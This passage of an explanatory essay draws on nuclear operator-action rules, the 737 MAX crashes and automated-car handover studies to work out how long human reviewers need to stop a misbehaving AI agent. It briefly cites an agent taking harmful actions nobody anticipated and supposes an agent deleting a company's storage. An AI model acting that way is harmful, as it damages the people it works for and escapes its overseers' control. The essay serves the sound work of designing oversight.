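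The panel worked through three more cases. In one complicated case, the demonstrated work took 24 minutes, and the experts' totals averaged only about one and a half times that. They eventually agreed on a factor of at least two, partly to leave time for correcting mistakes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had meant to use the result in a new regulation, but it abandoned that plan and now presents the factor as an illustration. That seems appropriate, because the factor depends so much on six people's judgement, and the Commission warns that such panels can suppress minority views and give a dominant member too much influence.

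Suppose a plant runs the simulator test on the same action, using 9 minutes as both the estimated time required and the margin. The crew times below are invented.

| Crew | Time taken | Time plus margin | Under 20 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 min | 16 min | Yes |
| B | 8 min | 17 min | Yes |
| C | 8 min | 17 min | Yes |
| D | 12 min | 21 min | **No** |

The average is 8.75 minutes, so the action passes the first test. Crew D also finishes 8 minutes before anything goes wrong. The action still fails, because on a bad day crew D might not finish in time, and the plant can't choose which crew is on shift when a fire starts. The owner has to change the design or the operators' task and test again, or consider automation.

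Under the British rule, no simulator would be needed to decide this. If these times were for a design-basis fault, the safety case couldn't count on the operator to start before minute 30. The work takes 4 minutes, so the fuses would come out at minute 34, which is 14 minutes too late. The designer would have to automate the protection or argue for an exception.

The fixed threshold is cheaper and harder to manipulate, but it will sometimes reject a person who could have responded in time. The demonstration is fairer to a quick, well-trained crew, although its reliability depends on the quality of the test. A designer can easily combine the two by applying a threshold to every action and keeping the expensive tests for the few where automation would be impractical or would cause harm of its own.

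### What an AI reviewer lacks

The nuclear methods depend on conditions that most organisations running AI agents can't yet match, the first of which is a list of known accidents. Engineers can calculate the time available because they specify in advance which pipe breaks or which pump fails. An AI developer can list harmful actions, but an agent may take them in a way nobody anticipated, as PocketOS's agent did. Such failures are more like severe accidents, where British inspectors distrust claims that people can act quickly.

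Nuclear operators and AI reviewers also differ in whether they have written procedures to follow. In the American simulator test, only actions directed by a procedure earn credit. A reviewer looking at an unfamiliar command usually has to work out whether it is harmful, and no procedure covers that. A company could, however, write a procedure for the halt itself, telling the reviewer to stop the agent when a certain alert appears and investigate afterwards. The reviewer's position would then be closer to the crane driver's, with a clear signal and one correct response. Some harmless work would stop too, and the comparison holds only if stopping leaves the system in a safe state.

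Nuclear crews also hold licences, practise regularly and have a minimum number of people on every shift. The person who reviews an AI system's actions may be an engineer or a clerk with other work to do, like the clerk on the phone in the payment example. A company could instead put trained reviewers on a rota with no other duties, but that wouldn't guarantee their attention. The NRC warns that operators in highly automated plants can miss things because they have too little to do.

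Simulator testing is the easiest of the regulators' conditions for an AI company to imitate. The company can replay recorded agent runs, insert harmful actions at random times and measure how long its real reviewers take to stop them. But the results will go out of date much sooner than a power plant's. A plant's owner controls changes to the control room and can check each one against the credited actions. An AI developer may replace the model several times a year, and the new one may work faster or fail in ways the reviewers haven't practised. The company would have to repeat at least part of the test with every new model.

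Reviewers need trustworthy information as well. In a nuclear plant, operators are the backup when automatic systems fail. A 2020 draft of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* describes a design in which the operators' displays and manual controls can't fail from the same cause as the automatic systems. A reviewer who sees only an AI agent's own summary of its work lacks this protection.

An AI developer can borrow the structure of the rule by choosing a period during which the system must stay safe with nobody watching, but it would be a mistake to copy the 30 minutes. That figure comes from power reactors, where diagnosis can be difficult, and ONR accepts that owners of simpler nuclear facilities may have good reasons not to use it. If the reviewer on call at night can take 40 minutes to reach a screen, then a hold, cap or automatic block has to prevent the harm for at least 40 minutes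 plus the time the reviewer needs to judge and cancel the action.

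## How aviation's fixed reaction times failed in the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, a figure it took from official guidance. The crews needed longer, and investigators found no study that supported the figure.

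### One second to recognise, three to react

The figure comes from test-flight guidance issued by the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. When test pilots try out a failure of the autopilot or flight controls, they deliberately wait before correcting it, allowing at least one second to recognise the failure and then one to three seconds to react. For autopilot failures, the FAA accepts a reaction time of three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, but one second during the approach and just after take-off, when it expects the crew to be watching closely (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023, *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*).

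The wait makes the test harder. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and could correct it almost at once, so the delay represents the slower response of an airline pilot who isn't expecting trouble. If the aircraft is still easy to recover after four seconds, the test shows that it can tolerate that delay, but not that an airline pilot would respond that quickly.

In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities observed that manufacturers seemed to treat the guidance as a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction.

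The test flight shows that the time available to pilots is at least four seconds. Manufacturers used the same four seconds as the time required, so comparing the two could hardly reveal a shortfall. An AI company would make the same mistake if it held an agent's payments for 60 seconds and then recorded 60 seconds as the time its reviewers need.

### What MCAS did in four seconds and in ten

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) they tended to push the nose up further. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

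The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigators, says that MCAS ran only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to start it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

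MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. As with other harm that accumulates, the total movement depended on how long pilots took to respond. In four seconds the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing's assessment assumed a pilot could easily overcome. On the two accident flights, the first recorded nose-down movements lasted 10 and 9 seconds.

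| Time before anyone intervenes | Movement at 0.27° per second | Movement at 0.20° per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s (assumed) | 1.08° | 0.80° |
| 9 s (Ethiopian Airlines) | 2.43° | 1.80° |
| 10 s (Lion Air) | 2.70° | 2.00° |

The last column is included because some press reports give the rate used in the assessment as 0.20 degrees per second. The joint review's figure is 0.27. The choice makes little difference to the argument, because at either rate the stabilizer moves two and a half times as far in ten seconds as in four.

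The four-second sum also covers only one nose-down movement by MCAS. Even if a pilot noticed the nose dropping and trimmed it back up within four seconds, MCAS would start again five seconds later, and the pilot would have to repeat the correction for as long as the sensor was wrong. To stop this, the crew had to move two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor. The budget therefore needed a second, longer time, from the first nose-down movement to the moment the crew moved those switches and left them there.

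### How the assumption lowered the hazard rating

Aircraft manufacturers rate the effect of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design must include. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", the category for failures that should rarely happen and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work.

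Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for the rating:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement because the trim wheel turned, the flight path changed or the control column became heavier.
- They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes moving the cutout switches.

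Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The testers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier.

The testers did not simulate the sensor fault. In a real flight, that fault also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause. But the cause determined which other warnings the pilots would face while they tried to work out what was wrong.

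Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that a failure can count as catastrophic if pilots take at least 10 seconds to counter it, and that the design must then include specific safeguards. Boeing's conclusion that pilots could react in four seconds or less was one reason for the lower "major" rating. The optimistic estimate therefore left pilots with less protection if it was wrong.

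Boeing already had evidence against the estimate. A company email from November 2012 shows that in at least one simulator session its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation. One employee asked whether training would make pilots quick enough. Another, who had flown a session and reacted faster, answered that the question needed more analysis. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the slow response, and no rule specifically required it to. In 2018 the company recorded that a response slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic.

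Boeing also had an occasion to reassess the hazards in March 2016, when it revised MCAS to improve how the aircraft handled near a stall at low speed. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after this change, and Boeing left the ratings as they were. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the updated software, even though MCAS could now move the stabilizer further and operate in more flight conditions.

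When responding slowly would be catastrophic, one slow response in a handful of sessions is the most important result of the test, even though it is easy to dismiss as an outlier. A designer who sees one should find out how often it would happen in service before using the average response time.

### What the three crews did

Three crews faced the failure. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident and landed safely.

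| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First nose-down movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| First response | Trimmed the nose back up | Trimmed the nose back up | Partly trimmed the nose back up |
| Cutout switches | Off, on again, then off for the rest of the flight | No recorded use | Off, then apparently on again |
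| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, 189 killed | Crashed, 157 killed |

Pilots could have stopped the first movement at any time with their trim switches, so its length shows that no crew did so within the assumed four seconds. The Ethiopian captain started to trim about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the assumed response time and about three seconds after the movement had ended.

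Even the crew that landed safely didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, then turned it back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. Turning it back on was risky, but it showed him what was causing the problem. He switched the motor off again, and the crew trimmed with the manual wheel for the rest of the flight.

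The crew of Lion Air 610 extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS couldn't operate while they were out. After the crew retracted them, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The pilots countered nearly all of these movements but didn't fully counter the last few, and they never took the one action that would have ended the problem.

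The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after MCAS moved the stabilizer a second time. But the stabilizer was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to Aviation Week, the force of the air made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. The flight recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had probably switched the motor back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

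The halt stopped the stabilizer from moving, but it didn't leave the aircraft in a safe state. An AI system's stop button can fail in the same way if it freezes an agent halfway through a change and leaves people to repair the rest by hand. If harm continues until the repair is finished, the response-time budget has to include the time for the repair.

### Where the four seconds came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, and said it was unclear what they were based on. The three-second reaction time appears to go back decades. The reviewers cite guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. Autopilots have since become much more reliable, and the reviewers doubted that pilots still watch them as closely. The three-second figure stayed the same even though better automation had made it less realistic.

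The FAA acknowledged that recognition time depends on the failure, but it required manufacturers to justify their assumed time only if it was less than one second. A manufacturer could therefore assume one second without justification, even for a failure subtle enough to go unnoticed for half a minute. Claims Journal (2020) reports that an expert panel appointed by the U.S. Transportation Department also criticised decades-old assumptions about how pilots would behave.

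The joint review cites research that found much slower responses. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) studied how well training prepares airline pilots for abnormal events. The recognition and reaction times of qualified pilots in active service were substantially longer than the FAA's figures, even when the pilots expected the event.

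Chandra and colleagues describe an older experiment that resembles the MCAS failure more closely. In 1997, Beringer and Harris put 25 general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small aircraft, in a simulator and made the pitch trim run away nose-up. The pilots took an average of 10.46 seconds to respond, and all but one took more than three seconds. Stopping the runaway permanently required pulling a circuit breaker, which took about another 35 seconds on average and nearly two minutes in the slowest case. Only three pilots chose the best sequence of actions. These weren't airline pilots, so the times don't transfer directly to the 737 MAX, but they again show a long gap between the first reaction and the one that solves the problem.

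Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, collected other results while looking for figures that FAA staff could use:

| Situation | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Urgent alert, simulator studies of the early 1980s | 2–3 s to detect, 5–6 s to decide, 1–2 s to begin acting: 8–11 s in total |
| Instruction to climb or descend to avoid a collision | 1–7 s |
| The same kind of instruction after a 40-second warning | Under 2 s |
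| Autopilot unexpectedly levels off during a descent | 18 s on average for the 7 of 16 pilots who responded correctly |

In the first row, the decision takes up more than half of the time. In the third, the pilots had already had 40 seconds to prepare. In the fourth, the average leaves out the nine pilots who never worked out what was happening, so a designer who used 18 seconds as the response time would be describing fewer than half of the people tested.

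Cardosi and colleagues conclude that no single figure applies everywhere, because response times vary with the task, the situation and the people. They also regard simulator results as a best case, since real flights involve fatigue, distractions and other problems that simulators leave out. I would therefore measure response times for each dangerous failure separately and then add a margin. Replacing four seconds with ten for every failure would be safer, but ten seconds would still be far too short for some failures and needlessly long for others.

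### Surprise and competing alerts

Boeing's simulator pilots had to diagnose only one problem, but the accident crews faced several, and the first warnings did not point to the stabilizer. The stick shaker suggested an imminent stall, and the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings had their own checklists. These warnings began around take-off, before the flaps were up and MCAS could move the stabilizer, so the pilots were already working on other problems when the nose dropped.

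The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong thing first. It compares the two crashes with the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which blocked airspeed probes triggered a series of failure messages. French investigators concluded that the crew couldn't use those messages to diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure.

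People can also pick the wrong procedure without facing many alerts. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Au seated qualified airline pilots in front of a poster of a flight deck and described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabilizer. None of the failures had its own warning light, and the pilots had difficulty identifying the causes and choosing the right checklists. Cardosi and colleagues add that the pilots tended to fixate on the most prominent sign and carry out the checklist that matched it, whether or not it was the right one. A poster can't reproduce a cockpit, but the pilots also didn't have to deal with noise, heavy controls or fear.

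A failure is much easier to recognize when the pilot expects it. A pilot who knows that the next test is a runaway stabilizer has diagnosed the problem before timing begins. The test therefore measures reaction time but omits most of the time needed to recognize the failure, which is often longer.

The same thing could easily happen in a test of AI oversight. Suppose an agent starts deleting a company's storage. In a drill, the reviewer gets one message about the deletion, but in a real incident they might also get alerts about failed backups, a crashed website and a rush of customer complaints, any of which could look like the main problem. The company should generate all of those alerts in the drill and make sure the one about the agent isn't always first or most prominent.

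Designers can shorten the time pilots take to diagnose a problem, as well as measure it. The NTSB wants cockpit systems to show pilots which action matters most when several alerts come at once. In the study of the descending autopilot, every pilot responded correctly, and sooner, when a cue showed that their input conflicted with the automation.

### The defence of standard times

The older approach can reasonably be defended on its record. In the letter accompanying the Joint Authorities Technical Review, its chair, Christopher Hart, writes that the existing standards for pilot response had served the industry well for decades. Over the previous five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. One passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years.

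Standard times are also practical because they let a regulator compare aircraft, they take no work to derive, and a manufacturer can't shorten them by choosing its quickest pilots. A test with a deliberate four-second delay is harder than one with no delay.

But the safety record is weak evidence that pilots respond in four seconds. Most flights never have a failure that tests the assumption, and when one does, the aircraft often tolerates a slower response. The figure could have been wrong for decades without causing a crash, as long as designers didn't rely on it heavily. MCAS did, because one faulty sensor could start the stabilizer moving and the design relied on the crew to stop it.

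Hart also asks whether the standards still suit complex, connected systems in which one failure sets off several alarms. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's majority staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), more bluntly treats two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system needed repair. Boeing was responsible for not passing on its 10-second result, but a company that followed the guidance honestly could have reached the same four-second figure.

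### What regulators and manufacturers have changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing, and then the makers of all other large American airliners, reassess failures to which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert that might accompany them. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned cockpit tools that help pilots find the main failure. The FAA first replied that it would review all seven, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

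The joint review proposed a more direct replacement for the fixed times. Manufacturers would have to justify and validate a recognition and reaction time for each failure, taking account of everything the crew would see and hear. Test pilots would then wait that long before starting to recover the aircraft. If airline pilots needed 15 seconds to respond to a failure, the test pilot would wait 15 seconds, and the aircraft would have to remain recoverable throughout.

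Congress included a similar requirement in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA may not certify a new or modified airliner with 30 or more seats, or a cargo version of one, unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Those assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and account for the scientific consensus on realistic response times.

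This bar takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under another section of the Act, 119(c)(6), according to the text of the law on govinfo. That section, reprinted in GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), first requires an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA rely on. The FAA's head must then issue any regulations he or she considers necessary to carry out the experts' recommendations. Under that wording, the FAA could finish the review, decide that no new regulations were necessary, and never trigger the bar. It isn't clear that the FAA has issued any regulations under that section, so the bar may not be in force as of late 2026.

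The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) set up a group of human-factors specialists to review the 737 MAX investigations. The group's 2023 report recommended that the industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times, covering both recognition and reaction. Manufacturers could still start from the standard times but would have to validate them in realistic conditions, including the effect of surprise, and change the design if pilots were slower. The report also listed the FAA's existing guidance, which still contained the one-second and three-second figures more than four years after the second crash.

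### Choosing the people to test

The reliability of a validated reaction time depends on which pilots were tested. Cardosi and colleagues explain that professional test pilots are a poor guide to how airline pilots behave, because experts process information differently and use different strategies to solve problems. The 2020 Act accordingly requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, including pilots from foreign airlines, in operational evaluations.

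The FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed airline pilots in the tests but had doubts about foreign pilots, because differences in language, training and culture would make the results more variable and harder to interpret. Those differences are also a reason to include foreign pilots, since manufacturers sell airliners all over the world and both 737 MAX crashes involved airlines outside the United States. Testing a narrower group would give less variable results, but they would not represent the pilots who fly these aircraft.

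GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) offers more detailed but non-binding advice. It suggests three to five crews for a certification test, with some pilots near the minimum experience needed to fly the aircraft and others with more than 3,000 hours. A test pilot who helped design the system or plan the test shouldn't be a subject. Training before the test shouldn't dwell on one failure, or the pilots will expect it. As of December 2025, according to GAMA, regulators required representative pilots but gave little detail on how to select them.

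Three to five crews can reveal a confusing design, but they are too few to establish that slow responses are rare. Suppose one crew in ten would respond too late. The chance that a test with *n* crews includes none of them is

$$0.9^{n}$$

which is 73% for three crews and 59% for five. The test would probably miss the problem. A nuclear plant can avoid this by testing every crew that will work there, but an aircraft manufacturer can't test every airline pilot in the world. It has to add a generous margin to the slowest time it observes, or design the aircraft so that a slow response isn't catastrophic.

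Most AI companies are closer to the nuclear plant in this respect. If 12 people take turns reviewing an agent's alerts, the company can test all 12. It should leave out the engineers who built the monitor, unless they also work those shifts, because they know what each alert means and may know what the drill contains. It should run the drill unannounced during ordinary work, because a reviewer who has been told when to expect a runaway agent is forewarned, as Boeing's test pilots were.

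## How long drivers need to take back control from automation

Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over from automated cars, and the average time ranges from under one second to about twenty seconds, depending on the experiment. Under the UN's rule for automated lane keeping, the car must prompt the driver to take over, keep driving while it waits, and stop itself if nobody responds, so the rule doesn't depend on any of those figures. In 2018, Uber relied on a person in a test car to prevent collisions, and the car's only alert came a fifth of a second before it hit and killed a pedestrian.

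### What the car does while it waits

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h with no input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system can't continue, for example because of roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask the driver to take over:

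1. At the start, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It also switches off any film or other distraction on its own displays.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger and adds one that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it stops itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s².

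The ten seconds are a minimum wait, and the rule doesn't assume that drivers will respond within them. A driver who needs 14 seconds may find the car already slowing down, but can still take over. A late response leads to an unnecessary stop, which carries some risk on a motorway, so a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while stopping to try to reach the hard shoulder.

If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, say at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to come to a standstill before the exit if the driver never answers. A car that travels at speed *v* for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers a distance of

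$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 200 metres while it waits for the driver to respond and then stops by itself. At 130 km/h it covers about 520 metres, which takes 19 seconds. An AI system that needs a person's decision by a deadline should likewise ask early enough to allow for both the wait for an answer and the time it takes to stop by itself.

The car can't always give ten seconds' notice of a danger, so the regulation requires it to handle imminent collisions, meaning those that braking at less than 5 m/s² wouldn't prevent. It must brake as hard as necessary, steer around the obstacle, or both. It may also delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or ignore the driver's inputs until then. The car may skip the ten-second wait and begin to stop immediately only if the car or the system fails severely, in which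 case it may no longer be able to meet all the other requirements.

The car must also check that somebody is available to take over. It must start a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. Otherwise, it looks for at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or moving the head, within the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning for up to 15 seconds and then makes the request. A driver who falls asleep could go 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. The car is still avoiding collisions during that time, and the delay would be far too long if the driver were responsible for doing so.

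### The rules adopted in 2026

These times still appear to apply. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists four later supplements, and none of their summaries mentions handover times. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They were not yet in force in early December. A United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, known as Regulation 185, and an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

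The new regulation relies more on a safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). It still includes handovers. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs shows that in May 2026 the drafters were discussing how a car should keep its user informed enough to take over. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from the older regulation if they have approval under the new one. Their manufacturers would then probably have to justify a handover time with evidence, much as American nuclear plants do, instead of relying on a fixed ten-second wait.

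### What 129 studies measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of evidence on takeover times. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies produced 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions.

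The mean of those 520 averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds covers only differences between the averages, not differences between drivers within a study.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what lengthens the response:

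| Condition | Average increase in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Visual request only, instead of a sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| More time available | 1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s |
| First takeover instead of the second | 1.00 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 s |

Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

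These takeover times are awkward to use in a response-time budget because they depend partly on how much time drivers have. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers who have longer use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A designer who measures takeover time under relaxed conditions therefore can't assume it will stay the same under pressure. Drivers might respond faster in an emergency, but several studies found that these quick responses included dangerously hard braking or steering.

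*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times, whereas the table shows the opposite. Heavy traffic gives drivers more to check but may also make them hurry, so the effect could depend on how each experiment was set up. Testing drivers in the expected traffic would therefore be better than adding half a second to the takeover time or subtracting it.

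### The average driver and the slow one

An average of 2.72 seconds may suggest that a four-second budget is generous. But a driver who responds late isn't helped by the others who responded early. Suppose a group of drivers averages 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds between individuals, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The standard deviation is invented, but the calculation shows how far the tail can extend:

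| Share of drivers who have responded | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5.6 s |
| 99% | 7.9 s |
| 99.9% | 11.7 s |

About one driver in six would miss the four-second limit, and one in 370 would need more than ten seconds. If a manufacturer's cars made 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 27 drivers a day would take more than ten seconds to respond, and by then their cars could already be stopping under the UN regulation.

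Real drivers could be slower than the averages from these experiments, which leave out people who never reacted before the simulated collision. Many experiments also tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Response times for drivers who are asleep belong to a different distribution. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say their results can't establish how much time is safe, and they urge researchers to publish every individual time. An AI company that drills its reviewers should likewise keep each result and count a missed alert as a failure, not as missing data.

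### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

Drivers can resume control before they are ready to drive well. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another activity to the steering wheel than to notice and process the request to take over. The movement is practised and simple once their hands are free, but drivers may still need to work out how fast surrounding cars are moving and which lane is clear.

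TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, describes a simulator study with 79 participants in which some drivers had been reading or watching a video and others had been watching the road. Both groups got their hands back on the wheel equally fast, but the distracted drivers then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. That isn't much in an empty motorway lane, and lane position is only an indirect sign of how well someone understands traffic. But a test that measured only how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel would have found no difference between the groups.

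In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), Gold, Happee and Bengler modeled how soon drivers responded and what happened next, including how close they came to a collision and how likely they were to crash. They used 753 takeovers from simulator experiments in which two crashed vehicles blocked the driver's lane, then tested the models on 729 takeovers from five other experiments, mostly by unrelated teams. The models predicted response time and crash probability accurately, but braking only moderately well. The time available, traffic density and previous practice mattered most, while age and what the driver had been doing beforehand explained little.

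This kind of result is more useful for a safety case than reaction time alone, because it estimates whether the driver will avoid the harm. But every original experiment used nearly the same obstacle, so the model may be of little use for predicting what happens in a handover in fog or on a bend.

A 2026 systematic review, as summarised by TinyFish, treats the time drivers need after responding to reach acceptable driving as a separate quantity to design for, and puts it at two to three times the takeover time. With the 2.72-second average takeover time, this would add 5.4 to 8.2 seconds, for a total of about 8 to 11 seconds from the request to acceptable driving. This is a rough estimate because the ratio and the average come from different sets of studies.

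The ten-second wait in the UN regulation doesn't guarantee this recovery period. If a driver takes the wheel after three seconds and the car confirms that the driver is attentive, it can hand over immediately, without waiting the other seven. The car needs only one sign of attention, such as the driver looking mainly at the road ahead, and a driver can do that without yet understanding what is happening there. The regulation does allow the car to keep helping with the steering and withdraw that help gradually, and it requires emergency braking to stay available.

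For AI systems, the recovery period matters most when a reviewer has to take over the work. For example, a reviewer finishing or reversing an agent's half-completed database move first needs time to learn what the agent has already done. Even the first decision will often take longer than a driver's, because the reviewer has to read and judge the proposed action.

### The Tempe crash

In the simulator studies, the car usually gave the driver a request. Uber's test cars in Arizona relied on a person to notice danger without one. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of them hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was travelling at 39 mph on impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and cameras:

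| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.0 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–1.5 s | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and delays braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
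| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The software did not identify the danger for the first 4.4 seconds. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when it began. The car first detected the hazard 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before it. On average, drivers in the simulator studies needed more than 13 times that long to take over.

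Even an immediate alert would probably have come too late for the operator, because only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. An alert when the software first detected the object might have been early enough. At the same pace, she would have taken control 2.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. But the software had not yet classified the object as dangerous, and an operator who heard an alarm for every unidentified object would soon learn to ignore alarms.

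Uber's plan therefore depended on an operator who was already watching. Such a person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, which the investigators concluded would probably have been enough. Two seconds would have been tight, because the average takeover took 2.14 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected on cars that require constant supervision.

The operator wasn't watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

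It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Researchers have found this in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants as well as in cars, and people detect failures less often when failures are rare. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. She chose to watch television, which most operators may not have done, but a safety plan that needs constant attention has to allow for people whose attention lapses.

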